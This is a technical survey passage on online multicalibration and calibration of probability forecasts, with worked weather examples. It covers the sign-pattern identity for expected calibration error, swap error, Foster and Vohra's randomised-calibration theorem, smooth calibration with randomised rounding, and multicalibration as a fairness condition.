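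Bounds can also differ from test to test. For one algorithm, Farina and Perdomo bound the error on each $h$ separately, by roughly the square root of the sum of its squared contributions over the rounds. A group that occurs on 100 of 10,000 days contributes at most 1 in absolute value on each of those days and nothing on the others, so its bound is $\sqrt{100} = 10$, ignoring constants and logarithms. A single bound for the whole class would be $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. One could state such bounds with absolute values too, but the signed form allows different bounds for $h$ and $-h$.

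### Sums of absolute values

The expected calibration error (ECE) needs more than symmetry because it adds up many absolute values, and each may need a different sign. Suppose there are $K$ bins and write $b_i$ for the total residual in bin $i$. Noarov and Roth use the identity

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} |b_i| \;=\; \max_{\sigma \in \{-1,+1\}^K}\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sigma_i\, b_i ,$$

where the maximum runs over all ways of assigning $+1$ or $-1$ to each bin. To prove it, note that $\sigma_i b_i$ is never more than $|b_i|$, so no signed sum exceeds the ECE. If each $\sigma_i$ has the same sign as $b_i$, the two are equal.

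Each signed sum is the error on one test function, which takes the value $\sigma_i$ when the forecast falls in bin $i$. The ECE is therefore the multicalibration error for the class of these $2^K$ tests, one per sign pattern. The class is already symmetric, since reversing every sign in a pattern gives another pattern. If the forecaster randomises, $b_i$ is the expected total, so the ECE here is that of the announced distributions, not of the forecasts drawn.

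Here is a record of 50 days in which the forecaster used three numbers, each with its own bin.

| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Wet days implied by the forecast | Total residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 9 | 8 | +1 |

The ECE is $2 + 3 + 1 = 6$. There are eight sign patterns, which come in four opposite pairs:

| Signs for 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | Signed sum | Sum with all signs reversed |
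|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| +, +, − | 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 | 2 |
| +, −, + | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | −6 |
| +, −, − | 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 | −4 |

The largest of the eight sums is 6, as the identity requires. A sign pattern amounts to a guess, for each bin, about whether the forecasts were too low or too high. Only the direction of the correction has to be right, not its size, as *V-ECE* (2026) points out for its estimator of calibration error. Guessing the wrong direction for the 0.8 bin lowers the sum from 6 to 4.

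An ECE of 6 is weak evidence against this forecaster. If the true chances of rain were exactly 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, independently each day, the ECE would still average about 4.1. Taking the maximum sets the signs after the outcomes are known, so every bin's chance deviation adds to the ECE.

It might seem enough to take one test per bin, with weight 1 inside the bin and 0 elsewhere, and add the negations. But that gives only the largest single-bin error:

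| Test class | Number of tests | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| The constant 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Single bins | 3 | 2 |
| Single bins and their negations | 6 | 3 |
| All sign patterns | 8 | 6 |

The negations let the class capture the −3 in the middle bin, but taking the maximum over single bins doesn't add their errors together. With $K$ bins, the ECE can be up to $K$ times the largest single-bin error, which happens when every bin has the same absolute error. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) avoids this factor $K$ in the analysis of its training method by using a class that contains the signed sums of bins.

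The number of sign patterns grows quickly with the number of bins, to more than a million for 20 bins. Error bounds usually depend on the logarithm of the class size, which is about 14 in this case, so the growth affects them much less. Noarov and Roth also show how to run their algorithm without listing the patterns.

Okoroafor uses a much smaller set of sign patterns, taken from the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square array of $+1$s and $-1$s in which any two columns agree in exactly half the rows. The squares of the signed sums average exactly $\sum_i b_i^2$, so at least one signed sum has absolute value $\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}$ or more, which is at least the ECE divided by $\sqrt{K}$. The four patterns in the left column of the sign table form such a set. Their squared sums are 0, 4, 36 and 16, which average 14, the same as $2^2 + 3^2 + 1^2$.

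With three bins this saves nothing, because the four patterns and their negations make up all eight patterns. With 20 bins, the ECE can be up to 20 times the largest error on the 40 single-bin tests and negations, but 64 tests are enough to bound it by about 4.5 times their largest error. Okoroafor proves that no fixed set of polynomially many tests does much better.

Sign patterns also help in proofs, because a signed sum is an ordinary sum and standard probability inequalities apply to it directly. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses this to show that a small error on a sample implies a small error in the population. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same identity to forecasts of several related quantities, such as the mean and variance of the length of a hospital stay, with a separate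 sign for each quantity at each forecast value.

### One group for all forecasts, or a different group for each

With groups, write $b_{g,i}$ for the total residual of group $g$ in bin $i$. There are now three natural ways to combine these totals:

$$\underbrace{\max_{g}\,\max_{i}\,|b_{g,i}|}_{\text{maximum}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\max_{g}\,\sum_{i}|b_{g,i}|}_{\text{sum}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_{i}\,\max_{g}\,|b_{g,i}|}_{\text{swap}} .$$

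The sum form is the ordinary binned calibration error (ECE) of the worst group. In *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ₁-Multicalibration*, Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla (2025) bound it directly. They note that earlier online algorithms first bounded a weaker form, such as the maximum, and lost accuracy when converting that bound to the sum form.

*Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* (2023) introduced the swap form of multicalibration, in which the worst group may change from one forecast value to the next. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines both the ordinary and the swap error for the online setting.

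Suppose the 50 days were split between the coast and the hills as follows:

| Forecast | Coast: wet days | Hills: wet days | Coast: total residual | Hills: total residual | Larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | +4 | −2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Sum of sizes | | | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The maximum form gives 4, which comes from the coast at forecast 0.2. The ordinary error is 5 because each group has an ECE of 5. The swap error is 7 because it uses the coast at 0.2 and the hills at the other two forecast values.

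A small swap error therefore implies a small ordinary error. For any one group, each $|b_{g,i}|$ is at most the largest such value in bin $i$, and the inequality still holds after summing over bins. The ordinary error uses test functions with one group for all bins and a sign for each bin, which gives $2 \times 2^3 = 16$ tests here. The swap error lets each bin have its own group and sign, which gives $4^3 = 64$ tests, including those 16.

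The converse holds only with a loss of up to a factor of $K$, the number of groups. Suppose group $i$ has a total of 1 in bin $i$ and 0 in every other bin. Then the ordinary error is 1 and the swap error is $K$. The ratio can't be larger, because each of the $K$ terms in the swap error is at most the ordinary error.

Rounding the forecasts to fewer values reduces the gap. Suppose the ordinary error is 0.01 per round, and we replace each forecast by the midpoint of one of ten equal intervals. Each of the ten terms in the swap error is then at most 0.01 plus the effect of rounding, and these effects add up to at most 0.05, so the swap error is at most $10 \times 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.15$. In general, Okoroafor shows that this kind of rounding turns an ordinary error of $\varepsilon$ into a swap error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

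The swap error is the stronger standard, but it can be easier to compute. Both errors are easy to compute when the list of groups is short. When there are too many groups to list, the swap error can still be computed by searching separately for each forecast value, with two calls to the search routine per value. Computing the ordinary error requires finding a single group that does badly across all the values, together with the right sign for each value. Okoroafor proves that even approximating the ordinary error to within a small constant factor can be NP-hard (as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast algorithm), although estimating it takes fewer samples than estimating the swap error.

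Single-bin tests are also useful for bounding the swap error. Farina and Perdomo use one test for each combination of group, bin and sign, which makes 12 tests in the 50-day example, and bound each error separately. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error in a bin containing $N_i$ forecasts is at most $\sqrt{N_i}$ even for the worst group there, so the sum of these bounds over all bins bounds the swap error. If 10,000 forecasts are spread evenly over 20 bins, the sum is $20 \times \sqrt{500}$, or about 447. A uniform bound of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ for every test would give a weaker bound of 2,000.

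## How is Foster and Vohra's calibration a special case, and why does it need randomised forecasts?

If no test in $H$ depends on the context, multicalibration is ordinary calibration, also called marginal calibration. Suppose the forecaster announces only the values $0, 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$, and let $H$ contain every function that assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to each of these values. By the sign-pattern identity, the multicalibration error over this class equals the expected calibration error (ECE) of the announced distributions. Because the class is finite, the error is sublinear on every test exactly when the ECE is sublinear.

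A review by the two authors whose theorem started the subject, Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measures it with a slightly different score:

$$C_T = \sum_v \frac{n_v}{T}\,(\rho_v - v)^2 ,$$

where $n_v$ is the number of rounds with forecast $v$ and $\rho_v$ is the fraction of those rounds on which it rained. This is the squared, per-round version of the ECE, and it tends to zero exactly when $\mathrm{ECE}/T$ does. For example, the 50-day record with an ECE of 6 has a score of $(20 \times 0.1^2 + 20 \times 0.15^2 + 10 \times 0.1^2)/50 = 0.015$.

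### A forecaster who expects to be calibrated

The question of whether a forecaster can be sure of being calibrated first arose in Bayesian statistics. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a forecaster with coherent beliefs, meaning one who has a single probability distribution over all possible sequences of weather and forecasts each day's chance of rain by conditioning on what has happened so far. Someone then picks which days to check, and can base each choice on anything known before that day's outcome, including the forecast. Dawid proved that the forecaster must believe, with probability one, that if infinitely many days are picked, the average forecast on those days and the proportion of them that are wet will approach each other.

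In multicalibration terms, the set of days is a test function that equals 1 on the chosen days and 0 on the others, and its value is each day's weight. The weight is fixed before the outcome, and the forecast is the forecaster's own expected value of the outcome, so each weighted residual has expected value zero given the past. The running total of these residuals is a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value. A martingale with bounded steps grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average residual on the chosen days tends to zero.

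But "probability one" refers to the forecaster's own beliefs, which can be unreasonable. In a comment published with the paper, Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person's beliefs are coherent, but their forecasts will soon prove very inaccurate.

A coherent forecaster can't learn from such a record. Suppose that every day the forecaster names a temperature they consider tomorrow's maximum equally likely to exceed or not, and that 80 percent of days turn out hotter. The forecaster believes these are independent events with probability 1/2, so the past days carry no information about the next one, and raising the forecasts in response would be incoherent. Dawid found this troubling for the theory of coherence. The conflict would disappear if some distribution gave calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence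 of weather, which he thought "doubtful, although not impossible".

### Why deterministic forecasts fail

Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that deterministic forecasts cannot guarantee calibration. Suppose Nature sees the forecast $p$ and makes it rain with probability $f(p)$, where $f(p) \neq p$ for every $p$. For example, $f(p)$ could be $p + \tfrac12$ for $p$ up to $\tfrac12$ and $1 - p$ above that. It then rains on about 80 percent of the days with forecast 0.3 and on about 30 percent of the days with forecast 0.7. Whichever value $p$ the forecaster keeps using, the frequency of rain on those days approaches $f(p)$, which differs from $p$.

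Dawid replied in the pages directly after the note, and his version needs no randomness at all. It rains if the forecast is below 1/2 and stays dry otherwise:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_t < 1/2, \\ 0 & \text{if } p_t \ge 1/2. \end{cases}$$

To see the damage, take the test $h$ that is $+1$ for forecasts below 1/2 and $-1$ for forecasts from 1/2 up. If $p_t < 1/2$, it rains, the residual is $1 - p_t$, and the round adds more than 1/2 to the error. If $p_t \ge 1/2$, it stays dry, the residual is $-p_t$, and the weight of $-1$ turns this into $p_t$, which is at least 1/2. So every round adds at least 1/2, and after $T$ rounds

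$$\mathrm{MCErr}_T(h) \ge \frac{T}{2} .$$

The ECE is just as large, because all the residuals at any one forecast value have the same sign, so they don't cancel. Binning can lower it only if some bin contains forecasts from both sides of 1/2.

Anyone who knows a deterministic forecasting rule can run it in advance and choose the whole sequence of outcomes before the first day. Every deterministic rule therefore has a fixed sequence of weather on which it is miscalibrated. For example, a rule that always forecasts a 1/2 chance of rain is miscalibrated if it never rains.

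A more sensible forecaster does no better. One of Dawid's examples is the forecast $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ wet days out of $n$, which is what a Bayesian would say who believes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain and starts with a uniform prior. Here is how this forecaster fares when Nature uses the threshold rule:

| Day | Wet days so far | Forecast | Outcome | Residual | Added to the error on $h$ |
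|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | Dry | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | Wet | +0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | Dry | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | Wet | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | Dry | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | Wet | +0.57 | 0.57 |

The pattern continues forever. The forecast is exactly 1/2 on odd days, which are always dry, and slightly less on even days, which are always wet. After 1,000 days, the residuals add up to only about $+1.5$, but the error on $h$ is about 501.5. By then the even-day forecasts have reached 0.4995. No user would care about the difference between that and 0.5, yet $h$ gives the two forecasts opposite weights.

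### Mixing two nearby forecasts

A forecaster who may randomise can escape by straddling the threshold. Let $D_t$ give probability 1/2 to the forecast $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ and probability 1/2 to the forecast $\tfrac12$. Nature sees $D_t$ but has to choose the outcome $y$ before the draw. The expected contribution to the error on $h$ is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(y - (\tfrac12 - \varepsilon)\bigr) - \tfrac12\bigl(y - \tfrac12\bigr) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2} .$$

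The error no longer depends on the outcome. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 0.005 per round whether it rains or not, compared with at least 0.5 for any deterministic forecaster facing the threshold rule. If it rains, the lower forecast contributes $+0.51$ and the upper one $-0.50$. If it stays dry, they contribute $-0.49$ and $+0.50$. Whichever outcome nature chooses, the two contributions nearly cancel, and their average is 0.005.

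The gap $\varepsilon$ must shrink over time for the error to be sublinear, meaning that the error per round goes to zero. A forecaster restricted to multiples of 0.01 can't get below 0.005 per round on this test, because for every distribution on that grid, at least one of the two outcomes gives an error at least that large.

This mixture handles only one test. If it rains every day, a forecaster who keeps mixing 0.49 and 0.5 has an error of about $T/2$ on the constant test. To pass many tests at once, the forecaster has to choose the mixture based on past errors, as the general algorithms do.

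### What Nature may see

Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the standard adversary as seeing everything the forecaster does except the randomisation. If this adversary, Nature, also knew today's draw $p_t$ before fixing $y_t$, it could return to the threshold rule and add at least 1/2 to the error in every round. A deterministic forecaster makes no random draw, so Nature knows the forecast as soon as it knows $D_t$.

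Keeping the draw hidden is a problem when people react to the forecast, but not with rain, which doesn't depend on what anyone forecasts. Suppose a road agency announces the chance of a traffic jam each morning. If the number is 1/2 or more, drivers stay at home and the roads are clear. If it is below 1/2, everyone sets out and there is a jam. The drivers are following the threshold rule, and tossing coins before the announcement doesn't help the agency, because the drivers respond to the result. Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, note that the need for secrecy makes it difficult to announce a randomised forecast publicly.

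### Foster and Vohra's theorem

Randomisation is enough to pass every test in the calibration class, including the threshold test. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) describe forecasting as a game in which Nature picks a data sequence and the forecaster picks an algorithm. Nature wins if the forecaster can't randomise, but a forecaster who can is able to bring the stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, whatever the data. The result circulated well before it was published, and Hart (2015) dates it to 1994.

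The 2011 review by Foster and Vohra gives a short proof based on the minimax theorem. That theorem concerns finite games in which one side's loss is the other's gain. It implies that if the forecaster could keep the expected loss below some level after being told Nature's strategy, then a single randomised strategy keeps it below that level without being told. The proof goes as follows:

1. Fix the number of rounds $T$ and allow only the forecasts $0, 1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$. The forecaster's loss is the score $C_T$. Both sides have finitely many strategies to randomise over.
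2. Suppose that Nature must reveal its strategy first, including any probabilities it uses but not how its coin tosses will come out. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day, given the history, and announce the nearest multiple of $1/k$.
3. On all the days with a given forecast, the chance of rain was within $1/k$ of that forecast. If there are many such days, the frequency of rain will be close to it too. The expected score is at most about $1/k$, provided that $k$ is much smaller than $T^{1/3}$.
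4. By the minimax theorem, some randomised strategy has an expected score at least this low against every strategy of Nature, revealed or not.

A large enough $k$, with a $T$ to match, makes the score as small as one likes.

The proof shows that a good strategy exists but gives no practical way to find one. A deterministic strategy specifies a forecast for every possible history, so there are $(k+1)^{2^T - 1}$ such strategies. With forecasts in tenths and only ten rounds, that is $11^{1023}$, a number with 1,066 digits. Other proofs give algorithms that a computer can run.

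The theorem has an intuitive explanation. Nature has no randomised strategy that beats every forecaster, because a forecaster who knew the strategy could use its probabilities as forecasts. The theorem also means that calibration can't be used to identify experts. According to the review, the calibration score can't distinguish a forecaster who knows the probabilities behind the weather from one who knows no meteorology.

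### From expected errors to the actual record

The definition of online multicalibration averages over $D_t$ in each round, but the user only sees the forecasts that were drawn. For one test $h$, the difference in round $t$ is

$$Z_t = h(x_t, p_t)(y_t - p_t) - \mathbb{E}_{p \sim D_t}\bigl[h(x_t, p)(y_t - p)\bigr] .$$

Nature fixed $y_t$ without knowing the draw, so even when we condition on $y_t$ and the whole past, $p_t$ still has the distribution $D_t$, and $Z_t$ has mean zero. The sum of the $Z_t$ is therefore a martingale, like the sum in Dawid's proof. But Dawid's probabilities are the forecaster's beliefs about the weather, which may be wrong, while these come from the forecaster's own randomisation, so the conclusion holds for any weather.

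Perdomo and Recht bound this kind of sum with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a martingale with bounded steps can stray. If the weights lie between $-1$ and $1$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\Bigl|\sum_{t=1}^{T} Z_t\Bigr| \le \sqrt{2T \ln(2/\delta)} .$$

To cover $M$ tests at once, we replace $2/\delta$ by $2M/\delta$. A forecaster who uses 21 values has $2^{21}$ sign patterns, about two million. Over a million rounds with $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for all of them is about 6,000, or 0.006 per round, compared with about 2,700 for a single test. With 95 percent probability, the ECE of the drawn forecasts exceeds that of the announced distributions by at most this bound. The realised errors are therefore sublinear whenever the expected errors are.

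This argument requires the draw to stay hidden. In the traffic example, $y_t$ depends on $p_t$, so $Z_t$ no longer has mean zero and the bound doesn't apply.

### Continuous tests

The forecasts can also stay deterministic if the tests are weakened. The function that Oakes needed has a jump at 1/2, and it could not have been continuous. The graph of a continuous function $f$ from the interval $[0,1]$ to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal at some point $p$, where $f(p) = p$. If the chance of rain varied continuously with the forecast, the forecaster could announce this $p$ and be right.

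A similar thing happens with tests. Kakade and Foster call a forecasting rule weakly calibrated if, for every sequence of outcomes, the average error tends to zero on every test $w$ that satisfies

$$|w(a) - w(b)| \le \lambda\,|a - b|$$

for some constant $\lambda$. Such functions are called Lipschitz. The more common name today is smooth calibration, usually with $\lambda = 1$. Kakade and Foster prove that a deterministic rule can achieve it.

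After 1,000 days of the threshold rule, the Bayesian forecaster in the table had an error of about 501.5 on $h$. But no test with $\lambda = 1$ and values between 0 and 1 has an error above 2.4 on the same record, because such a test must give almost the same weight to 0.4995 and 0.5. This forecaster isn't smoothly calibrated in general, though. If 500 wet days are followed by 500 dry ones, its forecasts start the dry spell near 1 and fall slowly, so the error on the constant test is about $-341$.

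Kakade and Foster's own rule, "Forecast the Fixed Point", does react to such errors. Each value $v$ on a grid of forecasts has a tent-shaped test $w_v$, which is 1 at $v$ and falls linearly to 0 at the neighbouring grid values. Let $\mu(v)$ be the average error on this test so far. The rule moves every grid value $v$ to $v + \mu(v)$, joins the results with straight lines, and forecasts a point where the resulting curve meets the diagonal.

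Suppose, for instance, that $\mu(0.4) = +0.02$ and $\mu(0.5) = -0.03$. Forecasts near 0.4 have been too low and forecasts near 0.5 too high. The corrections cancel at 0.44, where the tent at 0.4 has height 0.6 and the tent at 0.5 has height 0.4:

$$0.6 \times 0.02 - 0.4 \times 0.03 = 0 .$$

So 0.44 is a possible next forecast. (If the curve meets the diagonal slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, the forecast moves to the nearest valid probability.) Kakade and Foster prove that each $\mu(v)$ is at most $3/\sqrt{T}$ in size after $T$ rounds, whatever the outcomes. Sums of tents approximate any Lipschitz test more closely as the grid gets finer, so weak calibration follows if the grid gets finer slowly enough.

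### Back to ordinary calibration by rounding

A smoothly calibrated forecast still fails sharp tests such as $h$. Randomly rounding each forecast to a neighbouring grid value is enough to pass them, as long as the rounding preserves the mean.

Let the grid be the multiples of $1/N$, and let $p$ lie between $n/N$ and $(n+1)/N$. Write $\varphi = Np - n$ for how far along the interval it is. If we round up with probability $q$, the mean of the rounded forecast is $(n + q)/N$. This equals $p$ exactly when $q = Np - n = \varphi$. Therefore

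$$\mathrm{Round}_N(p) = \begin{cases} (n+1)/N & \text{with probability } \varphi, \\ n/N & \text{with probability } 1 - \varphi. \end{cases}$$

This matches the example in Kakade and Foster, where 0.8606 is rounded on a grid of hundredths to 0.87 with probability 0.06 and to 0.86 otherwise. Perdomo and Recht mistakenly swap the two probabilities in their example with $N = 20$, where the forecast 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.2 and 0.85 with probability 0.8. This gives a mean of 0.86 instead of 0.89. The mistake doesn't affect the main step of their proof, because the tent functions used there give the correct probabilities.

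Indeed, the probability of rounding $p_t$ to a grid value $v$ is just the height of the tent $w_v$ at $p_t$. The expected total residual at $v$ is then

$$\sum_{t} w_v(p_t)(y_t - v) = \sum_{t} w_v(p_t)(y_t - p_t) + \sum_{t} w_v(p_t)(p_t - v) .$$

The first sum on the right is the error on a continuous test, which smooth calibration keeps sublinear. The second is the effect of rounding. Added up over all grid values, it contributes at most the average distance that a forecast moves. A forecast moves up by $(1-\varphi)/N$ with probability $\varphi$ and down by $\varphi/N$ with probability $1 - \varphi$, so the average distance is

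$$\frac{2\varphi(1-\varphi)}{N} \le \frac{1}{2N} .$$

In the long run, the ECE per round is therefore at most $1/(2N)$, which is 0.025 for a grid of twentieths and 0.005 for a grid of hundredths. The martingale bound extends this result to the forecasts actually drawn, and slowly refining the grid brings the limit down to zero.

Even the Bayesian forecaster does much better against the threshold rule if we round its forecasts to tenths. Most of the wet days then get a forecast of 0.5, along with the dry ones, and the ECE over 1,000 days falls from about 501.5 to an average of about 16.

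Only the rounding has to be private, and each user can do it themselves. The forecaster can publish the deterministic forecast, and Nature can react to it. In the traffic example, the agency could publish forecasts from a smoothly calibrated rule, and drivers could respond however they liked. An observer who privately rounded the published numbers would still have nearly calibrated forecasts of traffic jams, even though Nature would almost know the rounded forecasts.

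Kakade and Foster wanted a public forecast of what all the players in a repeated game will do. Each player privately rounds the forecast and plays a best response to it. Kakade and Foster prove that the long-run frequencies of play approach a mixture of approximate Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. Foster and Vohra had earlier shown that when players use any calibrated forecasts, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which is larger and so gives a less precise prediction of play.

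### Many subsequences, long before "multicalibration"

Researchers in this literature knew that marginal calibration was weak. In their review, Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet, with a forecast each day of a 1/2 chance of rain. The forecasts are calibrated overall, on the odd days alone and on the even days alone. But it always rains after two dry days, which happens 25 times in 100 days, and the total residual on those days is $+12.5$.

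Foster and Vohra use the term "outcome-based checking rule" for a rule that selects rounds based on past outcomes, such as "the last two days were dry". A forecast-based checking rule also requires the forecast to lie in a given interval. If we treat the past outcomes as the context, both kinds of rule are test functions with values 0 and 1, and a forecast-based rule is a product $c(x)\,w(p)$ of a function of the context and a function of the forecast.

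The idea of checking many subsequences goes back to Dawid. His 1982 theorem covers any selection of days in which each day is chosen before its outcome is known, but it only concerns what a coherent forecaster must believe. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), Dawid proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet his calibration criterion must agree in the long run. He proposed treating the agreed values as the objective probabilities for that sequence of outcomes, relative to the information the forecasts take into account.

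A rich set of checks forces two forecasters to agree. If one forecaster's number is at least 0.1 higher than the other's on infinitely many days, a check can select those days. Their average forecasts on those days differ by at least 0.1, so the frequency of rain can't match both, and at least one forecaster fails. Marginal calibration doesn't force agreement. In the ten-day record, forecasting 0.6 everywhere was perfectly calibrated, and so was forecasting 0.8 on the coast and 0.4 in the hills.

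Agreement between successful forecasters does not show that success is possible. Later work used randomisation to show that it is. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, showed that one forecasting scheme can pass every test in a countable set (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). His result covers outcome-based rules, and Smorodinsky, Vohra and Sandroni (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, extended it to forecast-based rules. For any countable collection of subsequences and any countable division of the range from 0 to 1 into parts, they construct a scheme whose long-run average forecast matches the frequency of the event in every combination of subsequence and part, for every infinite string of data.

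A countable collection can contain every checking rule that a computer program could carry out, because one can list all programs. So there is a forecasting scheme that will, in the long run, pass every programmable test that compares forecasts with frequencies.

This is very close to multicalibration, and *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* credits these papers with the idea of calibration on many subsequences at once. The main difference is that the older theorems guarantee that the forecasts will match the frequencies on each subsequence in the limit, without a common deadline for all subsequences. Work on online multicalibration usually bounds the largest error over the whole class after $T$ rounds.

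Even the limit guarantee covers only countable collections of checking rules. Foster and Vohra note that forecasts that passed all checking rules would have a much stronger property called merging. Merging means that the forecasts will fit the future, which would require real knowledge of the weather, whereas calibration means that at some distant time they will fit the weather up to then.

A theorem of Sandroni's, which the review also presents, covers any test, whether or not it is based on frequencies, that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of rounds and, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are. For each such test, a randomised algorithm with no knowledge of the weather also passes with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ on every sequence of outcomes, so the test can't reliably expose an ignorant forecaster.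 Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones, and such a mixture is itself a test to which the theorem applies.

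## How is multicalibration as a fairness condition a special case?

Calibration researchers used checking rules to test forecasters. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) used much the same idea to protect the people whom the forecasts are about. Their paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced the word "multicalibration". It considers algorithms that estimate a probability for each person, such as their chance of repaying a mortgage.

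Its main example is a community whose members are, on average, unlikely to repay. A lender may profit more from an algorithm that focuses on learning about everyone else and gives all members of the community the same low forecast. If that forecast equals the community's average repayment rate, it is calibrated within the community. In an extreme case, half of the members are certain to repay, the other half are certain to default, and every member gets a forecast of 1/2. The lender may then refuse loans to the half who would repay, based on perfectly calibrated forecasts. The ten-day record has the same flaw, because the forecast is 0.6 for every day in both places.

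Requiring calibration on the reliable half as well would rule this out, provided that something in the data identifies that half.

### The 2018 definition

The paper works with a fixed population and a predictor $f$, a function that gives each context $x$ a forecast $f(x)$. Write $p^*(x)$ for the true probability of the outcome, given everything the algorithm can know about the case. For a group $S$, let $S_v$ be the members with forecast $v$. The predictor is $\alpha$-calibrated on $S$ if some part $S'$ of the group, containing at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of it, satisfies

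$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[p^*(x) - v \;\big|\; x \in S_v \cap S'\bigr]\Bigr| \le \alpha \quad\text{for every } v .$$

It is $\alpha$-multicalibrated on a collection $C$ of groups if it is $\alpha$-calibrated on every group in $C$.

The groups may overlap, and they need not involve race, gender or any other sensitive attribute. The paper covers all groups that some simple kind of rule can pick out, such as every group defined by the values of four attributes. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million such groups.

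The tolerance $\alpha$ is relative to the number of people who share a forecast. If it were a share of the whole population, a predictor could spread a group over many forecast values, with few people at each, and be badly wrong about all of them. The definition exempts a fraction of each group because some forecast values will have too few people for a reliable check. For the same reason, the paper's learning results assume that every group makes up at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population.

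### Group times bin

To write this with test functions, divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins $B_i$ of width $\lambda$. For each group $S$ and bin $B_i$, take the test

$$h_{S,i}(x,p) = \mathbf{1}[x \in S]\cdot\mathbf{1}[p \in B_i] ,$$

which is 1 if the person belongs to the group and the forecast falls in the bin, and 0 otherwise. Add the negation of each test to make the class symmetric. The population average of $h_{S,i}(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))$ is then the share of people in this category times their average residual.

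The paper's binned definition requires the average residual to be at most $\alpha$ in absolute value in every category that contains at least a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of its group. There are $1/\lambda$ bins, so the smaller categories together hold at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the group. Replacing the forecasts in each bin with their average gives a predictor that is $(\alpha+\lambda)$-multicalibrated in the first sense.

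Suppose a forecaster in the online game uses the same $f$ in every round and the cases are independent draws from the population. Then the expected multicalibration error per round on $h_{S,i}$ equals the population average above. The fairness condition is therefore online multicalibration for this class of tests, restricted to a fixed predictor and a fixed population.

The two differ in how they scale the error. With $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ all equal to 0.1, the smallest category that counts has $\alpha\lambda\gamma = 0.001$ of the population. To guarantee an average residual of at most 0.1 in that category, a single bound for all tests would have to be $0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0001$ per round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a total error of $\sqrt{T}$ falls to that rate after 100 million rounds. With Farina and Perdomo's separate bounds for each test, 100,000 rounds are enough,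 because the smallest category then has about 100 rounds and a total residual of at most about 10, which is an average of 0.1.

### Dropping the bin

If we drop the second factor, the test becomes $\mathbf{1}[x \in S]$ and the condition becomes multiaccuracy, which concerns only each group's average residual. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call this "accurate in expectation", but the now-standard name comes from *Multiaccuracy* (2018).

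Multiaccuracy allows a kind of unfairness that calibration rules out. Suppose everyone in a group has a true probability of 1/2, and the predictor assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the other half. The group's average prediction is correct, but people with the same true probability get opposite predictions. Calibration requires the average residual to be zero within each bin of predictions, and here it is $-1/2$ in the top bin and $+1/2$ in the bottom one.

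If the groups are too coarse, neither multiaccuracy nor multicalibration does much to stop a function from giving every member of a group the group's average score. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) describes a function that gives every image of a female doctor its true quality score and every image of a male doctor 0.5, the average for that group. The example is meant to show the weakness of multiaccuracy, but the function also satisfies the 2018 definition of multicalibration, because images with a score of 0.5 have an average quality of 0.5. *Bias Begets Bias* uses a different definition, which rules the function out by sorting images by their true scores instead of their assigned ones. Under the 2018 definition, the remedy would be to add groups that separate good images from bad ones.

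### From a sequence of forecasts to a single predictor

The batch setting of the 2018 paper and the online setting ask for guarantees about different things:

| | Batch | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Independent draws from one population | Any sequence, even an adversary's |
| Forecasts | One predictor, fixed after training | A new rule each round |
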